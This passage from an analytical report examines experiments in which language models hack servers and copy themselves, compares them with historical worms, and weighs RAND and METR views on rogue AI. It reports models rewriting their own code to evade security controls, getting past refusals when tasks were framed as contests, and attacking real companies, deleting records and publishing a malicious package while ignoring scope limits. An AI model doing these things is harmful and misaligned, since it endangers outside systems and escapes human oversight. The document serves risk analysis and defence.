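Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, combined the two steps in May 2026 (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The group gave each model the name of a target server running a web application with one deliberate flaw. The model had to find the flaw, use it to get login details for the server, and install an AI model there. A run counted as a success only if the new model answered questions.

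| Model | Model it had to install | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 37 | 6 | 16% |
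| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 12 | 33% |

The researchers asked only the four Qwen models, which are open-weight, to copy themselves, and three succeeded. The Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and had no access to their own files, so the researchers gave them Qwen's files to install. To copy itself, Claude would first have to steal its own files from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate therefore measures how well it breaks in and sets up another model. The Qwen model it installs is weaker, and succeeded only 19 per cent of the time when it attacked the same target.

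Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, and GPT's from zero to 33 per cent in seven. Most of Claude's gain came from getting better at installing a working model. Claude Opus 4 already took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but got a working model running in only two. GPT-5 never succeeded, but it logged in to the target in 45 of 47 runs. These targets were easy to break into, so the results are weak evidence of whether the models also became better at attacking difficult ones.

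The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 times and GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times. If refusals count as failures, their success rates fall to 7 and 15 per cent. The higher figures are more useful for estimating danger, because presenting the task as a contest or a safety test sometimes got round the refusals, and people can remove an open-weight model's safety training altogether.

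Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could go on to attack another machine. Starting from successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, they found that attacks succeeded 9 per cent of the time at the second machine and 6 per cent at the third. They then launched Qwen3.6-27B once on a server in Canada, with no further human involvement. It copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time. This single run shows that such a chain is possible, but if the model succeeded one time in three at each step, as it did against the first target, a chain of three would work only about once in 27 attempts.

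Outside experts thought the targets were too easy. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, and expected far less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that the researchers had also supplied the models with tools. Air and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Their targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and real web applications rarely store the login details for the server they run on. They expect the main obstacle outside a laboratory to be finding servers that a model can both break into and run on.

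### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, published a more complete test in June 2026. Their worm started on one machine with no information about the network. It had to find the other machines, identify each one's weaknesses, take control and install itself.

The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on one graphics processor (GPU). The researchers did not disclose which model, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. Models of this size had seemed too weak for serious attacks in earlier evaluations. Guan and colleagues thought that such models could plan an attack but lacked technical knowledge and lost track of long tasks, so they wrote a program around the model that divided the attack into stages, kept notes and supplied reference material when needed.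 The program also handled much of the routine work of installing a copy. The results show what the model and this program could do together, and the researchers withheld the details that would help someone rebuild it.

The test network had 33 virtual machines, which imitated servers, workstations and small connected devices running various versions of Linux and Windows. Each had at least one planted weakness. Some were published software flaws, including the one that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited. Others were errors such as default passwords, which no vendor can patch. The researchers ran the worm 15 times for seven days each.

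| Stage reached after seven days | Average number of machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| The worm identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| The worm took full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| A new copy of the worm was running | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper says the worm took full control of 73.8 per cent of the network, but that figure is 23.1 machines divided by the 31.3 whose weakness the worm had identified. The correct share of the network is 70 per cent.

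Individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded 44 per cent of the time. In two thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable method but written faulty code. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from another infected machine and with a different plan. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82 per cent of the time. The worm still failed to take control of 30 per cent of the machines in a week, so some were much harder to take over than others.

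#### New flaws and rewritten code

Guan and colleagues also set up machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm received published information about these flaws while it was running and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61 per cent). For two of the flaws, the information included public instructions for exploiting them. The model turned this information into working attacks without retraining, though it discovered nothing new. A conventional worm's developers would have to write a new exploit and send it to the existing copies, as Conficker's creators did with their updates.

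Several times, the worm also rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, sometimes to get around a security control on the machine, without being instructed to improve itself. The researchers therefore put every containment measure outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change it. They also checked the machines directly, because the worm might have altered the logs.

Earlier worms had limits written into their code. Stuxnet had an end date, and WannaCry's accidental kill switch worked because every unmodified copy checked the same domain. A worm that edits itself could delete such a check while fixing an unrelated problem, so its creators could not rely on a built-in limit to stop it.

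#### What the test left out

The worm is meant to run its model on GPUs it has captured, so that spreading costs the attacker nothing. Guan and colleagues had only 30 GPUs for all their experiments, so in the main runs every copy sent its queries to a shared pool instead. They tested running the model on captured GPUs separately, and the worm installed the model and started a working copy on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. They acknowledge that the worm may have spread faster in the main runs than it would for an attacker who started with one suitable machine.

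No machine had antivirus software or an active firewall, every machine could reach every other, and all of them were vulnerable. On a real network, the worm would have to find the vulnerable machines among many that are not. The experiment is strong evidence that a small model can adapt to very different machines, but because of these conditions it provides almost no evidence about how far the worm would get before somebody noticed it.

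### Small models on television boxes

A worm that needs a data-centre GPU can run on few machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether cheap household devices would be enough in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published on 12 October 2026. They concluded that small models might be months away from copying themselves across such devices.

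In one of several tests, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, or about $825 in total (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it slowly.

In another test, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to set up the software for running an AI model on nine types of hardware, and succeeded on eight. The model it installed was Llama3.1-8B, so here too one model was installing another, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026). When copies left notes for later copies, success at this task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent. Advice from Anthropic's far more capable Claude Opus 4.8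 made no measurable difference, so for this task a record of what had worked before seems to have helped more.

The researchers also built a network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices and released a worm on one of them. Among the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

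No worm in these tests ran on TV boxes and spread to other TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman's warning depends on a forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, the worm would have to work outside the simplified tests.

Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, objected that the testing software had launched the AI programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He said "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and still did not show what the headline claimed. His criticism of the experiment is fair, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. But some household devices are that poorly protected, so assuming no password is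 more realistic for a TV box than for a company server.

Such a worm would spread slowly. Red Code reports Anthropic's estimates of 28 to 51 hours to prepare devices with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, a worm would spread from one device to a million in about 60 days (20 doublings). At WannaCry's estimated doubling time of 1.2 hours, the same growth would take about one day.

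### Why closing one flaw no longer ends the spread

An adaptive worm can try any weakness it finds, so a machine stays vulnerable until its owner has fixed every weakness the worm could use. Patching a single flaw gives lasting protection only against a worm that has no other way in.

If each machine could have any of five weaknesses, and owners had closed each one on 90 per cent of machines, independently of the others, a worm that could use only one weakness could attack 10 per cent of machines, while a worm that could use all five could attack 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). In the running example of the Code Red-like worm, with infected machines cleaned after ten hours on average, owners had to patch about 86 per cent of machines to make the worm die out. Against a worm that could use all five weaknesses, they would have to close each one on about 97 per cent of machines (0.86^(1/5)). The real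 difference would be smaller, because missing patches tend to cluster on the same neglected machines. The adaptive worm also fails in many of its attempts, which lowers its rate of infection.

Some earlier worms also did not rely on a single flaw. The Morris worm had four ways in, and NotPetya used stolen passwords to enter patched computers. But their creators had chosen those methods before release, so defenders who analysed one copy could list them all and write instructions for everyone. Keith Bostic's advice to rename the compiler stopped every copy of the Morris worm. Nobody could write such a list for the Toronto worm, because its options depend on the machine it is attacking and on whatever information about new flaws it receives.

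Defenders could still look for the worm itself. The Toronto worm left recognisable traces, such as repeated connections to unusual ports and the reuse of the same stolen passwords on many machines. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and they warn that an attacker could use the same model to find ways to avoid detection. Filtering by content would also become much less effective if the worm's copies came to differ from each other, as Moore and colleagues calculated for ordinary worms in 2003.

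### Removing some of the machines

The Toronto worm has no command channel that police could seize. Its copies divide up the targets and share the passwords they find. Copies on machines without a GPU send their queries to infected machines that have one, and switch to another if that machine goes offline. Copies can attack cleaned machines again, so cleaning a machine helps little if the weakness is still there.

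Guan and colleagues overstate the worm's resilience when they write that disabling any subset of the infected machines does not neutralise it. Only five of the 33 machines in their network were meant to have a GPU, and copies without access to a model could not plan an attack. Defenders could therefore halt the worm by finding and disconnecting every infected machine that ran the model, much as the police operation against GameOver Zeus had to reach the relays as well as the ordinary peers. They would have to disconnect them all at about the same time, and some might belong to other organisations or be in other countries.

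A worm could also use stolen accounts with commercial AI services. This would give it access to stronger models, but the companies could notice the traffic and close the accounts. The Toronto researchers left this option out to show that their worm did not need it.

Splitting a model across household devices would remove the dependence on a few valuable machines. However, each group of 15 TV boxes would need all its members, or replacements for them, to keep running the model. Owners switch off or unplug these boxes, and Zhou and Freeman's results do not show how well a group spread across different home networks would work.

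### The limits that remain

The models in the Toronto and Palisade tests needed GPUs with about 80 gigabytes of memory. These are common in data centres, but few servers reachable from the internet have one. Air and colleagues estimate that their two smaller Qwen3.6 models would also fit on the most powerful consumer graphics cards, so the number of possible hosts is growing.

Slammer fitted into a single network message, while the files of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them would take 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit a second and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. A worm can avoid some of this delay by downloading the model from a public website, as some copies did unprompted in Palisade's tests. Defenders could block the model at that central source, but blocking a popular open-weight model would also affect its many legitimate users.

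A worm of this kind creates visible activity by moving very large files, keeping a GPU busy and probing neighbouring machines. Red Code lists warning signs for household networks, including unexpected connections between devices and AI programs running for long periods on consumer hardware. On company networks the signs are harder to interpret because AI developers routinely move large models around. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for an organisation to detect an intrusion, while the Toronto worm reached half its network in about five days.

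**Speed.** The Toronto worm had to query its model hundreds of times for each target. It took five days to grow from one machine to 16, which would take about five hours at WannaCry's estimated rate. The number of infected machines also grew roughly linearly at first, not exponentially as in the epidemic model. With only 33 machines this may mean little, but it suggests that new copies did not speed up the worm in proportion to their number. Guan and colleagues expect defenders to have less time as models become faster and cheaper to run.

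None of the experiments tested whether a model could develop an exploit as powerful as EternalBlue. Halstead and Righetti regard developing such an exploit as the main obstacle to another WannaCry. The Toronto worm relied on known flaws and careless settings, as do most real intrusions.

### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use AI models to look for weaknesses in their own networks before a worm does. Unlike a worm, they can give the model full access and a list of every machine, run it on proper hardware, and use the strongest commercial models instead of one small enough to fit on a hijacked GPU. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and patch flaws. Presumably it would run only on networks whose owners have agreed to it, whereas Welchia patched machines without permission.

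The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that AI models are already finding thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, and that Palisade expects AI agents eventually to dominate both attack and defence. It calls the future balance between attack and defence an open question. Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if they can also fix them faster, and Guan and colleagues want automated ways to check that a patch works. Slow testing and rare maintenance shutdowns have often delayed patches, as with Welchia in the US Navy and Conficker in factories.

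Dividing a network into sections that cannot freely contact each other can limit a worm's spread even when defenders don't know which flaw it will exploit next. The Toronto network had no such divisions, which its designers call the worst case. A worm that could reach only five machines from its starting point would have to find a way into the next section, however many kinds of attack it could devise. WPP's partly separate systems helped limit its losses from NotPetya in the same way.

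## What the record implies for adaptive software

Most of what stopped past worms and botnets worked only because the program could not change itself or needed people to keep it running. The table lists the main cases, with times measured from release until most of the spread ended or the operators lost control. The last column is a judgement, based mainly on the Toronto worm, which chose its own attacks, sometimes rewrote its code and had no command channel.

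| Case | Code | What halted it | Time to containment | What remained | Would it halt an adaptive worm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Fixed | Patches and a renamed compiler | About 2 days | Stray copies for a month | Only until it found another way in |
| Code Red, 2001 | Fixed | Its own date limit | About 14 hours | Monthly returns | No, it could delete the limit |
| Slammer, 2003 | Fixed | It ran out of targets, and networks blocked its port | About an hour, too late for most machines | Infected servers awaiting repair | Only if it kept to one port |
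| Storm, 2007 | Maintained | Its operators apparently moved to a new botnet | More than a year | The successor, Waledac | Not if it had no operators |
| Conficker, 2008 | Maintained until 2009, then fixed | Defenders blocked its domain names, and its authors stopped | About 3 months, incompletely | Nearly a million machines after six years | No, it would need no orders |
| Stuxnet, 2009 | Maintained until 2010 | Antivirus software, then an end date | 1 to 3 years | A few hundred active computers | Antivirus software in part, the end date no |
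| GameOver Zeus, 2011 | Maintained | Defenders took over every channel at once | Nearly 3 years | 138,000 machines a month later | Only if it relied on those channels |
| Emotet, 2014 | Maintained | Police seized its servers and replaced its update file | More than 6 years | Its operators, who returned after 10 months | Only if it took updates from servers |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Fixed | An accidental kill switch | 7 hours | Copies still circulating in 2026 | No, it could delete the check |
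| NotPetya, 2017 | Fixed | It disabled its own hosts and could not leave connected networks | Hours | Wrecked computers | Network divisions yes, the rest only by chance |
| ChainDrop, 2026 | Maintained | npm deleted infected packages | More than 8 hours | Infected computers and stolen credentials | Yes, where one company controls the route |

The longest containment times mostly reflect how long defenders took to organise an operation. Once police acted against Emotet, they took it over within a week. In five of the eleven cases (Code Red, Storm, Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya), the malware creators' choices or mistakes accounted for much of the containment.

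### Grounds for reassurance

Every outbreak in the table ended or shrank until most people could ignore it, and major worms became rare after 2004. In *AI Replication*, an essay on a security blog, Rohlf (2024) complains that people who fear self-copying AI rarely consider earlier autonomous programs and what held them back.

He gives several reasons for the decline of worms besides faster patching. Good exploits became too valuable to spies and criminals to waste on an easily detected worm. Operating systems began to place programs at unpredictable memory addresses, which makes many flaws harder to exploit reliably. Internet software also became more varied, and defenders got better at diverting traffic from infected machines to sinkholes.

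An AI system that copied itself would also need memory, storage and usually GPUs, which it would have to earn, steal or hijack. To hijack a remote server, it would have to find flaws in software it could not inspect. Human attackers have the same difficulty, and Rohlf thinks this is why they so often rely on phishing or insiders. He concluded that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term.

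One premise of that conclusion no longer holds. Rohlf wrote in October 2024 that no existing model could exploit systems in real time, but models in the Palisade and Toronto experiments have since broken into weakly defended machines and installed working copies. His points about hardware and access still apply.

Conficker lasted longest on forgotten PCs and old factory computers, which could not run a capable language model. An adaptive worm would need some expensive machines, and the people who pay for them tend to notice when someone else is using them. Rohlf does not make this argument.

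### Grounds for alarm

The Morris worm is the only one of the eleven programs that clearly disappeared because people removed it, and it spread on a small network whose administrators often knew one another. NotPetya disappeared because it disabled the computers it needed to keep running. The others left behind infected machines, operators still at large, or copies that other people could modify.

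Luck also helped several times, as with WannaCry's kill switch, Slammer's choice of port and the package worm that broke a project's tests. Conficker's creators hardly used the millions of machines it infected, which Halstead and Righetti attribute to fear of criminal repercussions.

Luck explains the size of these outbreaks better than it explains why they ended. WannaCry would eventually have run short of unpatched machines even without its kill switch. The failure to eradicate worms is more alarming. Conficker's remaining copies are mostly a nuisance because nobody writes new code for them. Copies of an adaptive worm could write their own code, so a few hundred surviving copies might be enough to start another outbreak.

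For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether agents used inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

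The study's terms would tend to hide bad news. A company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. The study also concerns agents inside AI companies, where powerful hardware is nearby, whereas a worm on strangers' computers would have to find such hardware first.

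### Grounds for setting the record aside

Both arguments may rely too heavily on past cases. Every program in the table carried attacks that people had chosen, and patches, content filters and kill switches all work because defenders can predict what the next copy will do. If a worm devises its own attacks as it spreads, these eleven examples provide little evidence about how its outbreak would end.

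In the simple epidemic model, the code and its surroundings fix the initial infection rate β, which falls as owners patch. An adaptive worm could raise its own β by learning which attacks work. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, copies that read notes from earlier copies became much better at setting up AI software, which is weak evidence for this kind of learning.

This objection is persuasive about fixed code but weaker about code that people maintain. The operators of Conficker and GameOver Zeus kept changing their programs in response to defenders, so the people and program together formed an adaptive system, although a slow one. A worm as resourceful as those operators would probably be at least as hard to contain, since it could respond in hours rather than the days or weeks they took.

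Much of the record also concerns problems unrelated to how the program got in. Owners ignored warnings, providers neglected to pass on notices, and nobody had the authority to make everyone act. These problems would remain if the worm were cleverer.

### Hardware and the chance of being noticed

Rohlf himself describes money as a way around the hardware problem. A reward for reporting a software flaw can reach tens of thousands of dollars, which he thinks is enough to rent computing for several months. He puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, which could in theory pay for training new models. An AI system could also save resources by running at lower precision.

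Software that rents its hardware has a weakness that no worm in the table had, because the hardware's owner keeps billing records and can end the contract. Software that hijacks a GPU avoids this weakness but has to keep the GPU busy without its owner noticing. Either way, defenders would have a limited set of places to look, though the set will grow as capable models run on cheaper hardware.

Detection has also improved. Halstead and Righetti point out that modern security tools look for suspicious activity as well as known code, so a single device scanning a network may set off an alarm. This should work against a worm nobody has seen before. It would work less well against one that spread slowly, as Staniford and colleagues warned in 2002.

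People don't always recognize a suspicious act, even when they have a record of it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test in January 2026. Anthropic was running the model and keeping full records, but it did not identify the incident until August.

### Whether AI helps defenders more

Rohlf expects AI to help defenders considerably and attackers only marginally, because attackers already have the advantage and defenders have more to gain. Halstead and Righetti divide the question into stages and are less optimistic about the near term.

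AI helps attackers find flaws and write exploits, and it helps vendors find flaws and write patches, but it does much less to get those patches installed. New models with these abilities are therefore expected to raise the risk of worms for two weeks to three months after release. After six to twelve months, defenders may start to benefit, because vendors can use the same models to remove flaws before selling new software. Defenders also benefit if they and attackers tend to find the same flaws.

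The threat from adaptive software depends heavily on how quickly owners patch their machines. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users installed a patch after about 100 days. If the rest followed at a constant rate, about two thirds of machines would still have been exposed after 59 days, the interval between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry. In 2021, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail servers, owners patched 80 per cent of servers within 10 days and more than 92 per cent within 23. Halstead and Righetti think this was probably faster than usual because the attacks were already under way. Even at that speed, an attacker whose AI wrote an exploit within a day or two of the patch would find most servers vulnerable.

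They also estimated the financial cost of the change. They call an exploit "elite" if it needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker extensive control and works on more than 10 million systems. In their scenario, freely downloadable AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one in three months. They combined their own range of damages with estimates of attackers' ability and willingness, and calculated that this scenario would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

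These figures are uncertain because between 17 and 21 people answered each round of the underlying survey, only a few of them were cybersecurity experts, and the questions concerned a hypothetical event. The median estimate for when AI would reach the threshold was 2031 among the experts and 2029 among forecasters with strong track records. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better at writing exploits than the models available during the survey.

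Most survey respondents expected less risk if companies kept the models on their own servers with protections against misuse, or gave trusted defenders four months' unrestricted use before a public release. Several doubted that four months would be enough. Conficker's history supports their doubt, since many machines remained unpatched years after a fix appeared.

The estimates describe a future with more worms like WannaCry. They leave out worms that change their own code after release, which would add a different problem. Such worms can also get in through default passwords. AI might help an owner find these passwords, but someone still has to ask it to look and then change them.

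### A program with nobody to arrest

Rohlf, who is otherwise reassuring, concedes that the threat of prison would not deter an AI agent: "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." This matters because deterrence may have prevented more damage than the list of arrests suggests. If fear of prosecution kept Conficker's creators from using their botnet, it prevented more damage than most takedowns did.

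Arresting the operator ended the Kelihos botnet, which had returned after every earlier takedown. If a program ran without an operator, there would be no one to arrest, and defenders could not rely on the greed and caution that made criminals predictable.

If defenders removed every copy of a program that had no operator, it would be gone unless somebody released it again. Emotet, by contrast, came back because its operators were free to rebuild it. But defenders would have to follow containment with eradication, which has seldom succeeded, while with a botnet they could often settle for cutting off the operator.

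Many adaptive worms would still need a person to release them. Whoever released the Toronto worm, for example, could be arrested for it, as Morris was convicted for releasing his, but the arrest would not remove the copies already made.

Rohlf suggests building models so that other computers could identify them or limit their abilities by sending them a particular text. He accepts that criminals could remove this feature, and that deliberately adding a weakness goes against normal security practice. Copies of WannaCry without its kill switch appeared within two days. The idea would be more useful for a model that escaped by accident, since nobody would have removed the feature beforehand.

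### Electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and AI hunters

If an independent AI system did spread worldwide, governments would have few tools designed to counter it. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme options. He assumed a catastrophic threat and considered only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. This excluded local measures such as dividing networks or cutting power to a data centre, which have more support in the history of worms.

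A nuclear warhead detonated in space creates an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and antennas. At its full strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. A metal-sided building with no windows would reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, and many large computing centres may have similar protection. One warhead would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 warheads, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

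Other nuclear powers might mistake detonations meant to disable an AI system for the start of a war. The electromagnetic pulse would also damage the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the system, and the system might recover from backups. Vermeer finds that using such a pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting power to specific sites would be better where the targets are known.

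**Internet shutdown.** This could take three forms:

- Network companies constantly announce which internet addresses they can reach. If all the largest ones withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of these companies are outside the United States.
- Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system, and nine of the twelve are American. Shutting the servers down would make most name lookups fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired. A program that used numerical addresses might not be affected.
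- Crews could disconnect the physical hubs and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 hubs and 600 cables, including planned ones. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest hubs and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes.

All of these would at best contain the AI system, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet. Sites that turned off email during the Morris outbreak had this problem on a smaller scale. A shutdown can also disable a defence such as WannaCry's kill switch, which worked only while computers could reach its domain.

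Vermeer describes two speculative tools for fighting a hostile AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the hostile AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the hostile AI's copies and delete them. Both tools would have to break into other people's machines, as Welchia did, and cope with an opponent that fought back.

The hunter might have much more hardware, since it could use whole data centres while the hostile system had to steal what it could. But Vermeer doubts that the hunter could be both independent enough to win and restricted enough to remain under human control. He treats a kill switch for the vermin as optional, partly because the hostile system might find and use it. Without one, the vermin could become another program that nobody can remove, and might survive for a long time, as harmless copies of WannaCry have.

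Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but that none of the three would be reliable. He recommends preventing such a crisis and agreeing on plans with other countries beforehand. The record supports planning ahead, since the Conficker Working Group had to recruit registries in the middle of a crisis, while the operation against GameOver Zeus had its partners ready before it began. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

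### Models that entered real systems during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. An outside company had built the tests, in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

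| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, and used a stolen login to enter a security company's database | PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the session later ran out of time |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Four separate runs attacked the same company |
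| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated outside accounts | It stopped after recognising that they were real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task | Anthropic found the incident about seven months later |

None of these models spread. Each incident involved a single copy working on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other copies, pursue another goal or hide. The models ran on computers that people could switch off. In all these respects, a worm is a closer precedent for runaway software than these incidents are, and a maintained botnet is closer still.

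The incidents are better evidence of how such a problem could begin. People wrote the worms in the table to spread, even if some spread too far. Nobody told Mythos 5 to attack strangers, yet its package reached 15 outside computers through a public package registry, the kind of route Shai-Hulud had used. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, so ordinary developers may have escaped only because PyPI acted quickly.

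The same run tested Rohlf's argument about resources. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI. To get one, it tried to obtain a phone number, looking for cryptocurrency and trying payment credentials to pay for it. This failed, and it eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Routine sign-up checks took up most of the session and delayed the model far more than the fictional company's defences did, but they did not stop it.

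In Anthropic's replays of the runs, written limits also held only some of the time. Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, and stronger hints that they were real made little difference to what it did. Telling it outright that the target was a live computer on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped it 90 per cent of the time when that was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time after three more steps of its own work. Stuxnet's end date, by contrast, was a check against the computer's clock, and it still worked three years after the worm's release.
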